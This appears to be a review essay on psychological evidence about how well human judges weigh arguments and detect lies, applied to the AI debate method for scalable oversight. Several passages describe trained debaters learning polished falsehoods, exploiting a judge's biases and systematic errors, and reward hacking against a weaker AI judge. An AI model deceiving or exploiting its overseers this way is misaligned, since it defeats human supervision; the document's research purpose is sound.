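# Psychological evidence on how well people evaluate arguments and detect deception

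## What a human judge of an AI debate has to do

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for rival answers to a question, and a person, the judge, picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address a problem with training AI on human preferences. In much of AI training, people compare a system's outputs, and the training adjusts the system towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. They may not be able to if the output is a proof thousands of pages long, and the system can then learn to produce answers that only look right. Debate adds a second system, which is rewarded for exposing flaws in the first one's answer.

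Training pushes debaters towards honesty if human judges tend to reward the sounder argument, but towards polished falsehoods if judges tend to reward those. Psychologists have long studied related questions, mostly without AI in mind, such as how people weigh arguments, whether they can spot a liar, and how jurors cope with expert witnesses. How far their findings apply to AI debate depends on what the judge has to do.

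### How a debate runs

In the basic version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins and the other loses. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system plays against itself many times and shifts towards the moves that win. The strongest Go programs were trained this way.

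*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates the procedure with the example of choosing a holiday. A person asks an AI assistant where to go. One debater, Red, answers Alaska, and the other, Blue, answers Bali. Red then points to a hidden flaw in Bali: the person's passport will not arrive in time. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no further reply, so Bali wins.

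The judge in this example may well change sides twice, since Bali looks better at first, Alaska looks better after the passport objection, and Bali looks better again after the reply. For this reason, Irving and colleagues would end a debate when one debater no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

The judge never hears most of the arguments that bear on the choice. Red could have objected that Bali is too hot, and Blue could have answered that this person prefers heat to cold. Such exchanges, including others about flights, jet lag and cost, form a tree, and the debate follows only one branch. If Red is good at predicting which objections will succeed, and the one it chooses fails, the judge has some reason to think the others would have failed too. The judge can't infer this if Red is bad at choosing objections.

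Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a simple, fast algorithm. Such an algorithm can solve problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed answer, and every problem in the class PSPACE by judging a perfectly played debate. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists believe it is far larger. Their example is counting the prime numbers below a very large number. One debater states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats until a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether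 that number is prime.

This was offered only as an analogy, but it shows that the scheme assumes a judge who gets the last small step right. Human judges may find even a small step hard, since it may contain unfamiliar technical terms, leaving them to check an inference without understanding its words. The rules also go against habit. Because a debate follows one line of argument, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. But a judge who has heard one stirring point and one weak one may still believe the stirring one after the weak one has turned out to be misleading.

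### The hypothesis and the threshold

Irving and Askell hypothesize that when both debaters play as well as possible, each giving the argument that a human finds most convincing, the resulting answers are true and useful. The 2018 paper rested on a narrower claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the honest opponent only has to find one inconsistency.

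The judge may not notice the break, or may not care about it. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate arguments by what one already believes instead of by their logic. A debater might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and the opponent might be unable to change the judge's mind.

Irving and Askell therefore conjectured that debate acts as an amplifier. A judge who can follow arguments they could not have devised, and who gives up a bias once somebody points it out, would reach better answers with debate than without it. A judge who welcomes misleading evidence and dismisses corrections would do worse with debate, because the debaters would learn to supply that evidence. Debate would then help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. They described this threshold as "only intuition". They noted that the region between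 harm and help might be very wide, or that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They did not claim to know which side of the threshold people are on.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) called for experiments with people playing the debaters, because the AI of the time could not sustain a debate in ordinary language. Each experiment should establish whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. This is a stricter test than whether honest debaters usually win, because untrained human liars may lose for lack of practice.

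They also set out criteria for a good task:

- The experimenter knows the correct answer independently of the debate (the ground truth), and the false answer is plausible.
- The debaters know more than the judge, and a complete proof would not fit within the length limit.
- The judge can check some facts, and nothing except the arguments gives the liar away.
- There are enough questions, judges and debaters for the statistics to mean something.
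- If possible, the task touches a known bias and resembles real work.

Irving and Askell admitted that these conflict. For instance, an expert who can debate an interesting question may have no talent for lying about it. Researchers have since run several such experiments, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the results as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists the problem of whether people could tell which of two copies of a strong model is right when one criticises the other.

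### Weighing arguments, spotting liars, holding out

Several abilities can lead a judge to the right side of a debate, and psychologists have mostly studied them separately. One is rating an argument's strength, which means working out how much it should change a reasonable person's confidence in its conclusion. People can do this with a written argument and no speaker present. Another is telling whether a speaker is being deceptive, which can be tested with a simple statement such as "I was at home on Friday" instead of an argument. A third is resisting persuasion by a false case, which experimenters measure by whether people believe the falsehood afterwards.

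Suppose the passport office in the holiday debate has just suspended its expedited service, which makes Alaska the right answer. Blue knows this but promises a passport in two weeks anyway. Anna correctly works out that a two-week passport would answer Red's objection, but she never doubts that one is available, so she picks Bali. Ben senses from some evasive wording that Blue is lying, but he cannot find the fault in the reply and feels bound to go by the arguments, so he also picks Bali. Carla hates the heat, so she stops reading at the word "Bali" and picks Alaska. Only Carla chooses correctly, and she does so without evaluating an argument or detecting a lie.

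Carla would have resisted a true case for Bali just as firmly. She would get a perfect score in an experiment that used only false cases, so a fair test has to include true ones.

### Measuring a judge

The simplest measure of a judge's performance is the percentage of debates in which they pick the true answer. Guessing at random between two answers would score 50% on average, but a better baseline is often the judge's accuracy from the question alone. If a judge would score 58% without the debates and scores 60% with them, the debates have added two percentage points.

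When people judge statements one at a time, as in most lie-detection experiments, percentage correct mixes two things together. Signal detection theory separates them, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection and jury decisions among its uses. The theory treats each statement as producing an impression of dishonesty in the listener, stronger for some statements than for others. The listener says "lie" whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. The hit rate is the share of lies that the listener calls lies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truths that the listener calls lies. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the average impression that lies make and the average impression that truths make:

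d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.69) is about 0.5. A d' of 0 means that the listener cannot tell lies from truths. A separate measure, c, captures response bias, which is the tendency to favour one verdict whatever the evidence. It is the negative of the average of the same two z values. A listener with no bias has a c of 0 and, in this example, one who is reluctant to call statements lies has a positive c.

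Imagine two listeners who each hear 100 lies and 100 truths:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Percentage correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed listener | 0.69 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Trusting listener | 0.31 | 0.07 | 62% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The two listeners separate lies from truths almost equally well. The trusting listener scores lower because of truth bias, a tendency to judge most statements honest. These calculations assume that impressions of lies and impressions of truths follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if they don't, d' shifts with the cut-off and no longer measures discrimination alone.

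A debate judge has to reject one of two answers, so a general readiness to believe people cannot settle the choice. Being able to compare the answers also helps. On the same assumptions, and if the two statements do not influence each other, a listener with a d' of 0.99 would pick out the lie from a pair about 76% of the time. Percentages from lie-detection studies and debates are therefore not directly comparable. Debate judges can still be biased in other ways, for example towards whoever spoke last or the answer they favoured beforehand.

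A judge is well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. A judge who claims to be 80% sure in each of 50 debates is well calibrated if they are right in 40 of them, and overconfident if they are right in only 30. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had judges give probabilities to assess their calibration. If a judge is at 50% after a debate, the question is unsettled but the judge has not been misled. Michael and colleagues argued that debate could remain useful even with such outcomes, as long as judges are not confidently wrong.

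None of these measures fixes how far a particular argument ought to move somebody. Bayes' rule does, and in its odds form it is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the answer is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is false. Say a judge puts the odds that Bali is the better choice at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Blue then quotes a guidebook passage praising Bali. If guidebooks contain such passages about 90% of the places that would suit this person and 30% of those that would not, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the judge should move to even odds, or 50%. A second judge who began at 75% should end at 90%. Both judges have treated the evidence correctly and still disagree, so disagreement after seeing the same evidence is not by itself a sign of bias.

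The calculation changes when an interested party picks the passage. If Blue could find an equally favorable passage about 81% of the unsuitable places, the ratio drops to about 1.1, and the first judge should move only from 25% to 27%. Red's failure to find an answer is also evidence, but it means little if Red is a beginner and much more if Red is an expert. To weigh an argument properly, a judge therefore also needs some idea of how skilled both debaters are.

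### Where a debate differs from other tests of judgment

Few experiments in psychology closely resemble a debate, and only some of the differences favour the judge. The judge of an AI debate has only text, so results that depend on seeing or hearing the speaker may not carry over. Irving and Askell wanted to rule out "tells" such as tone of voice, eye contact or the pause while a liar invents something, because an AI debater might have none.

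A debate also has two opposing speakers, and each has a reason to raise objections that someone reading one essay or watching one suspect would have to think of alone. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to persuade the judge.

In debate experiments, one of the two answers is usually false by design. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers, may choose the same one, and don't have to lie. Irving and colleagues still assigned a liar in their experiments, because people may be inclined to be honest when a trained system would not be, and because if an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the better strategy.

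The debaters are experts and the judge is a layperson. Experimenters usually imitate this gap by letting the debaters read material that the judge cannot see. The gap also causes problems separate from lying. In one informal debate about theoretical computer science that Irving and Askell describe, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never realised it, and the judge sided with the liar. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions.

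The judge must be able to check some facts, or they have no basis for choosing between the debaters. Two debaters who have seen a coin land can argue forever without giving a judge who hasn't seen it a way to tell who is right. In Irving and Askell's trials, the judge could check only a single sentence from Wikipedia or one pixel of a hidden picture, and this worked by forcing the liar to commit to a claim about something the judge could look at.

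Psychologists have had less reason to study training than any other feature of AI debate. Ordinary liars and advocates get little feedback on what works, whereas AI debaters would practise against a judge, or a model of one, until they stopped improving. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debaters trained against a weaker AI judge, concludes that debaters learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them, for example with tight word limits. Human judges may or may not be as easy to exploit. Irving (2025), in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains why measuring their average accuracy would not settle the question. Random errors average out over enough judgments, but systematic errors, which a judge makes predictably on certain kinds of question, do not. Trained debaters could steer towards those questions, so a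 judge who errs on one ordinary question in a hundred might err on most of the questions that decide the debate.

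## The argumentative theory of reasoning and its tests

People do badly on many simple tests of logic. Suppose every card with a vowel also has an even number, and one card has no even number. That card cannot have a vowel, but a review of such experiments found that about 40% of participants fail to draw this conclusion. People who miss such a short inference seem like a poor safeguard against a misleading AI system.

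The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think these tests put reasoning in the wrong setting. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they argued that people reason poorly alone because reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. They expanded this argumentative theory into a book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). If they are right, the judge of a debate does the part of reasoning that people do best.

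### Why listeners need arguments

The argumentative theory starts from the risk of deceit. People learn much of what they know from others, who sometimes gain by misleading them. A few signals can't be faked. For example, only a strong stag can carry large antlers, and nobody can falsely say "I am not mute" aloud. Most human statements, though, can be false. If listeners believed everything, liars would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile.

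Listeners therefore screen what others tell them, a practice Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. They adjust their trust to the speaker's competence and goodwill, something children begin to do at about three. They also check whether a statement fits what they already believe. When it doesn't, they can reject it or, if they trust the speaker enough, change their minds.

Because of this screening, listeners also reject true information from people they have no particular reason to trust. Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) gives the example of Sarah, who is about to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he just says "take line B", but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning. Martin has started from something Sarah will accept and shown her that his conclusion follows from it. She still takes his word about the trains, so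 the argument only reduces how much she needs to trust him.

Speakers argue for whatever serves their interests, including falsehoods. If listeners couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, they would gain nothing by paying attention to arguments. Mercier and Sperber infer that people are reasonably good at evaluating arguments, and that speakers and listeners have pushed each other to become more sophisticated.

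In the argumentative theory, "reasoning" means only thinking that attends to the reasons for a conclusion. Even this kind of thinking ultimately rests on intuition. Most people can see that "I think, therefore I am" is a good argument, although philosophers still dispute why it is. In a longer argument, each step has to seem right to the listener. A listener who lacks the concepts a step depends on may have no reliable intuition about it, which is common when laypeople judge experts.

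### Lazy speakers and demanding listeners

The theory's central prediction is that people produce arguments and evaluate them in very different ways. Somebody trying to persuade has little use for the other side's arguments, so speakers should show a strong myside bias. They should also be lazy, making little effort to anticipate objections. In another of Mercier's examples, Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah could object that her commute would get longer, that she has had the longer commute for years, or that the route is unpleasant. Waiting to hear her objection is less work for Martin than preparing for all of them.

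Listeners have different incentives, because they lose both by accepting a bad argument and by rejecting a good one. They should therefore be demanding, but still willing to accept a strong argument for a conclusion they dislike.

Good evidence supports the claim about speakers. When the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people what causes failure at school, they tended to give superficial arguments and failed to anticipate objections. Yet when Kuhn and colleagues (1994) presented mock jurors with a verdict different from their own, nearly all the jurors could argue against it. People can evidently find objections, but they seldom look for objections to their own views, so in a debate the opponent has to raise them.

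In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested both halves of the prediction by having people unknowingly evaluate their own arguments. The 237 online participants answered five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and explained their choices. They then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from somebody else, and could change their minds.

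On one problem, the experimenters falsely told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as a stranger's. When the experimenters later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, and the main analysis excludes them. A second experiment, with 174 participants, repeated the procedure.

| Participants who did not notice the switch | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
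|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |

The second experiment also measured whether people changed their answers while producing arguments for them. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote a justification and could revise the answer as they wrote. On the problem that the experimenters later manipulated, 17% of those with a wrong answer changed it, as did 13% of those with the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Justifying an answer did not help people see whether it was right, but reading the same justification presented as a stranger's did.

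It helped only to a degree, since participants still accepted about a third of the arguments for wrong answers and rejected more than 40% of the arguments for right ones. If a rejection counts as calling the argument bad, these rates correspond to a d' of about 0.65, which is modest discrimination. The design may slightly overstate their ability, because participants whose original answer was wrong saw the correct answer presented as their own, and some may have recognised it as correct without finding any fault in the argument against it.

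An article about the study in Discover magazine, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggested another explanation: the participants in the analysis simply weren't paying attention. In the first experiment, 64% of the people with the right answer noticed the switch, against 41% of those with a wrong one, so the analysis does leave out many of the better reasoners. Carelessness could explain why the rest failed to recognise their own words, but it's harder to explain that way why they rejected more of the bad arguments than of the good ones.

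### Why the right answer spreads in groups

The theory's best-known evidence comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

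The correct choice is E and 7, but only about 10% of people working alone get it right. An odd number on the back of the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7. Many people pick E and 4 instead. The 4 can't break the rule, because the rule allows an even number to go with a consonant. The K can't break it either, whatever is on its back.

In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) had people discuss the task in small groups, and 70% to 80% of them solved it. Other experiments have found smaller but still large gains, such as from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

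Once one member of such a group understands the problem, the whole group usually adopts the right answer, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". This happens because the answer is easy to demonstrate. The member who understands it only needs to ask what would happen if there were a vowel behind the 7, and the others can check the point using only the rule.

Mercier and Sperber argue that group members don't just defer to whoever seems cleverest, because transcripts of the discussions show that most participants change their minds only after somebody has convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Cleverness would also be a poor guide, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the task. And some groups solve a problem that none of their members had solved alone. Extra motivation doesn't seem to explain the groups' success either, because paying people for correct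 answers barely improves their performance.

The members of these groups wanted the same thing, unlike two debaters. Mercier holds that discussion works only if the participants share some incentive, even if it is just a wish for accurate beliefs. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, and participants learned as much as they did in ordinary groups, despite their conflicting interests. This result is more encouraging for debate, but the researchers attributed it partly to feedback from payoffs. A debate judge usually gets no such feedback, since the right answer may be unknown.

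### Arguments or confidence

A group member who understands a problem may also sound more confident than the others, so their confidence, rather than their arguments, could persuade the group. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate the two effects in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014).

In their first experiment, 42 students solved three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately answer 10. After answering, each student read a written argument by an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident its author had been. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched to it in 18 of 40 cases. In the 35 cases where students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one, none switched.

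The second experiment used a harder problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married.

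Of the 166 participants who gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason, 65 switched after reading a single argument for the right one, and 62 of these could then explain that answer correctly. None of the 19 who had already understood the problem switched to the wrong answer. People who were very sure of their wrong answer switched as readily as those who were less sure (42% of the more confident half and 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance).

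Two follow-up experiments resemble a debate more closely. In one, participants read an argument for each answer, and 21 of the 50 who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while the five who had been right kept theirs. In the other, the experimenters changed the question so that "there is no way to tell" was correct, but kept the same two arguments. Only one of the 26 people who had chosen the correct answer abandoned it after reading them. The argument for "yes" persuaded people when it was valid but almost nobody when it wasn't, so they can't have been convinced by its wording.

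Students then discussed the Linda problem face to face, where they could see how confident the others were. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which somebody had already solved the problem adopted that person's answer, including four whose most confident member had been wrong. In five groups, one person won over several others who had all agreed on a different answer, so these groups were not just following the majority.

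Ten-year-olds showed the same pattern on two arithmetic problems. Of the 15 groups where a child had found the right answer, 14 adopted it. On a third problem, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only eight of 13 such groups did, and groups often adopted the most confident child's answer even when it was wrong. The children who had solved that problem could justify their answers, but Trouche and colleagues suggest that they found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

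They also acknowledge that other researchers have found a larger role for confidence, even with adults and easy mathematics. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had people solve problems in pairs. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, as did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. One cause is that people who are alone in having the right answer, and unsure of it, may never mention it (Aramovich and Larson, 2013). Debaters have a strong incentive to speak up, so debate should largely avoid this problem.

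In the 2014 experiments, the people who resisted false arguments had already solved the problem themselves, and the arguments came from people who had made an honest mistake, not from anyone trying to mislead. A debate judge may have no answer of their own and may face a false case that a capable system has built with care, so the experiments don't show that false arguments would fail in a debate. Even when the argument was valid, more than half of the people who had a wrong answer kept it after being given a sentence or two of argument.

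### Questions without a short demonstration

Psychologists distinguish intellective tasks, which have an answer that people can demonstrate in words or mathematics, from judgemental tasks, which don't. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two. Estimating a quantity and forecasting an election are closer to the judgemental end, as are many of the questions people would want an AI system to help with.

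Groups tend to do better than individuals, but the gain varies by task. In Mercier's comparison of several studies, groups sometimes did two or three times as well as individuals on problems with a demonstrable answer. The gains were no more than about 30% for medical diagnosis, economic and political forecasting, judicial decisions, biology problems and lie detection.

People also give more weight to confident estimates when they revise their own numerical estimates after hearing other people's. Koriat (2012) found that combining group members' separate answers to perceptual and general-knowledge questions, weighted by each member's confidence, could reproduce the outcome of group discussion. Since this method doesn't use the arguments made in the discussion, those arguments probably added little.

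Sometimes the better arguments support the wrong answer. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, and the children did worse after discussing it. Trouche and colleagues point out that 13-year-olds had probably never encountered this distinction, and that the wrong answer may have reflected a better grasp of the physics they did know. Mercier and Sperber similarly argue that the geologists who opposed continental drift in the early twentieth century reasoned well from what people knew at the time. These explanations defend human reasoning, but they also imply that a judge who reasons well can still pick the wrong side.

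Groups face a different difficulty when the relevant facts are scattered among their members. In a hidden-profile experiment, the experimenter distributes information so that group members can identify the best choice only by pooling what they know. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, Bell and Cole. All three know about Bell's two strengths, but each knows about only one of Cole's three strengths, a different one for each person. Everyone therefore starts out preferring Bell by two strengths to one, although Cole would win by three to two if they shared everything.

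Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave student groups a problem of this kind, and the groups usually failed to choose the best candidate. Members tended to talk about what they all already knew. In an experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), three-person groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start found it more often, even if nobody had initially favoured it.

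Debate builds in this kind of disagreement and gives each debater a motive to mention any fact that helps its side, so it should be good at bringing out hidden facts. But the judge may not be able to believe them, because a debater arguing for Cole has a reason to invent a strength for Cole that members of an experimental group don't have. In the selection task, a listener can check the decisive point by thinking about it. A fact from a document that only the debaters have read is more like the coin toss that only they saw, and the judge needs some way to verify it.

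### Objections to the theory

In a commentary published alongside the 2011 paper, the psychologist Jonathan Evans accepted much of the evidence but thought the paper underrated solitary thought. Reasoning may have evolved for argument and then acquired other uses. People can imagine the consequences of actions nobody has tried, which Evans suggested is why politicians have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945. He also thought the theory neglects the link between general intelligence and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

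Mercier and Sperber reply that they call argument the main function of reasoning, not the only one. They attribute much of what Evans describes to other abilities, such as imagination and planning, which need not involve weighing reasons. This answer depends on their narrow definition of reasoning. Mascarenhas (2019), reviewing their later work, similarly concludes that they have explained one important part of what people call reasoning, without discrediting earlier research on the rest.

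Other critics doubt the evolutionary story. Prehistoric arguments left no archaeological evidence, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge the danger of telling a "just so story". They answer that a mechanism's function should be evident in how it works today. If reasoning evolved to improve private judgment, people should look for evidence against their own beliefs. People instead have a myside bias, as expected if reasoning evolved to persuade others.

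The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran replied that a different history could produce many of the same traces. Reasoning might be for private deliberation but have the form of a conversation because people learn it by conversing. They also saw a tension in the theory. If reasoning is for winning arguments, discussion should entrench people in their views, yet groups often find the truth. Mercier and Sperber say this objection leaves out the listener, who uses reasoning to find out what is true.

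Judges of AI debates don't need this dispute settled, because the experimental findings on how people produce and evaluate arguments would hold even if the evolutionary account were wrong. The account matters more for predicting what will happen in untested conditions, such as a debate between AI systems far more skilled than any human speaker. An ability that evolved to evaluate the arguments of ordinary people might not work as well on the arguments of such systems.

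The philosopher Maralee Harrell, who also commented on the paper, argued that untrained people are generally poor at understanding and evaluating arguments. She distinguished an argument's content (what its premises and conclusion claim) from its structure (how the premises support the conclusion). Mercier and Sperber answered that many of the studies she cited test skills such as diagramming an argument, which people can argue well without, just as they can speak fluently without being able to parse a sentence. Their answer is reasonable for a chat about where to live, but a debate judge may have to remember which claims the conclusion depends on and notice when one of them has been refuted, which is closer to the skill Harrell had in mind.

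The objection that matters most for debate is that people also evaluate arguments in a biased way, as experiments on prior belief seem to show. Mercier replies that these experiments don't separate evaluating an argument from thinking of counterarguments. People may fairly judge the strength of an argument against their view, but then think of counterarguments that nobody is there to answer, and end up as convinced of their view as before or more so. In support, he notes that people change their minds much more readily in discussion, where somebody can answer their objections.

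If this is right, debate should reduce the bias, because a debater can respond to what the judge is likely to be thinking. But experimenters usually see only a person's final view, and a fair evaluation followed by one-sided rebuttal can look just like a biased evaluation. Mercier himself lists as an open question whether prior beliefs, or trust in the source, distort the evaluation itself.

Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's standing will affect how much effort listeners put into understanding an argument, but not what they conclude once they have made that effort. They say a valid proof should convince competent readers even if a scoundrel wrote it. They report an experiment in which Trouche, Shao and Mercier attributed equally strong arguments to highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how participants rated the arguments.

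### What the theory predicts for a judge with no stake

Mercier and Sperber's theory is mainly about two people who disagree and try to convince each other, each both speaking and listening. They did not design it for neutral judges. Ideally, a debate judge only listens and has nothing to gain from either answer.

The prediction is partly favourable, because a judge with no position to defend has no motive to look for arguments on only one side and can spend the whole debate evaluating what the debaters say. If one debater can show the right answer in steps the judge can check, the judge should usually accept it, even if the other debater sounds more confident.

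Having no stake may also make the judge less careful. Mercier and Sperber say that whether people genuinely evaluate an argument depends on how much they care about its conclusion and disagree with it. Trouche and colleagues likewise say that people examine an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion. A judge who neither cares nor disagrees might therefore let weak arguments through. The theory suggests giving judges a stake in being right, for example by paying them for accuracy, while leaving them indifferent between the answers. The opponent's objections would supply the disagreement the judge lacks.

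Mercier also expects that when people reason alone about a question on which their intuitions conflict, they will settle on whichever side they can find more arguments for. A judge who has heard two plausible cases may be in roughly the same position, and could favour the debater who made more points over the one who made the decisive point. The theory also predicts that once the judge starts to lean one way, they will scrutinise arguments against the favoured answer more closely than arguments for it.

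The theory implies that a judge's accuracy should depend heavily on the question. Accuracy should be high where a debater can demonstrate the answer with premises the judge accepts, and lower where the judge has to take facts on trust or lacks the concepts to follow the decisive step. The theory does not predict how often a judge will be right.

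## Experiments on telling strong arguments from weak ones

The argumentative theory suggests that a judge with no stake in the answer may weigh arguments carelessly. Social psychologists tested a version of this idea decades ago by varying how much a proposal would affect the people listening to it.

### Strong arguments and personal stakes

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) asked each of 145 students at the University of Missouri to rate the broadcast quality of a recording that argued students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating.

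The researchers told half the students that the university might make the change the following year, and the other half that it would take ten years, after they had left. They also varied whether they credited the report to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school, and whether the recording contained eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

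The students then gave their own opinion of the exam. These are their average scores, in units of roughly one standard deviation:

| | Change next year | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam might affect, strong arguments produced scores about 1.1 units higher than weak ones, while the source made a difference of only 0.1. Among the other students, the source made a difference of about 0.7. The strength of the arguments made a difference of about 0.3, which could have been due to chance.

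The students with nothing at stake remembered as many of the arguments as the other students, so they had apparently been listening. Students who remembered more arguments did not tend to agree more. A quiz on what the debaters said would therefore be a poor way to check whether a judge had weighed their arguments.

Petty and Cacioppo built these findings into the elaboration likelihood model, which describes a central route to persuasion, where people think about the arguments, and a peripheral route, where they rely on a simple cue such as the speaker's expertise. People are more likely to take the central route when they are motivated and able to think, so distraction should push them towards the peripheral one. Sharing the evaluation with others may have the same effect, which is a possible drawback of panels of judges. In another of the group's experiments, rhetorical questions made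 uninvolved listeners think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of involved ones.

Other experiments found similar patterns. In Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, the arguments in a magazine advertisement mattered more to students who were involved with the product, while celebrity endorsers mattered more to uninvolved students. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* describes two experiments in which people observed a conversation where one of the two speakers was more visually prominent. Involved observers weighed the arguments regardless of which speaker stood out, while less involved observers gave more superficial ratings.

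The results have not been entirely consistent, though. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation that found the usual pattern in two experiments, calls earlier results "somewhat unstable". In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole and colleagues (2016) tested the related prediction that argument strength matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Among more than 3,000 participants, strong arguments were more persuasive overall, but the difference was no larger for people who enjoy thinking. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017), in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications*, did find the predicted difference after changing the materials and procedure. There is thus better evidence that people respond to argument strength than about what makes them respond more.

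A debate judge probably falls somewhere between the two groups of Missouri students. The judge has no personal stake but has the job of finding the right answer, whereas the students thought they were rating a recording. If the debaters are two copies of the same AI system, the judge also can't rely on credentials, as the uninvolved students did, because neither debater has better ones.

### What made the arguments strong

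Petty and colleagues chose their arguments by a pretest, calling them strong if readers had mostly favourable thoughts about them and weak if readers mostly thought of counterarguments. The strong arguments had therefore already impressed one group of students, so it is not surprising that they persuaded another.

This circularity doesn't undermine the finding about personal stakes, because the pretest couldn't guarantee that the gap between strong and weak arguments would be wider for students whom the exam might affect. But it means the experiment can't show that attentive people recognise sound arguments. A clever fallacy that fooled the pretest readers would have counted as a strong argument, and involved students who were persuaded by it would have seemed to show good judgment.

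In this case, the strong arguments do look better on inspection, since they relied on data and the weak ones on anecdotes and opinions. But they may also have differed in valence. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports that the usual materials mix up an argument's strength with its valence. Roughly, strength is how well an argument supports the claim that a policy will have some consequence, and valence is how desirable that consequence is. Higher test scores across a university may be more appealing than a good job for one stranger. Someone who responds only to valence would favour whichever debater promises the more desirable consequences.

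Circularity is a particular problem when predicting how debate will work, because training, like the pretest, selects arguments that convince people. To find out whether those arguments are also sound, researchers need a measure of strength that doesn't depend on readers' reactions.

### Probability as an independent standard

Logical validity is a poor measure of how strong everyday arguments are. Most of them, including many good ones, are not logically valid, and an argument can be valid without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. *Rational argument, rational inference*, a review of this research, gives the example "God exists, because God exists", which is valid because its conclusion must be true if its premise is.

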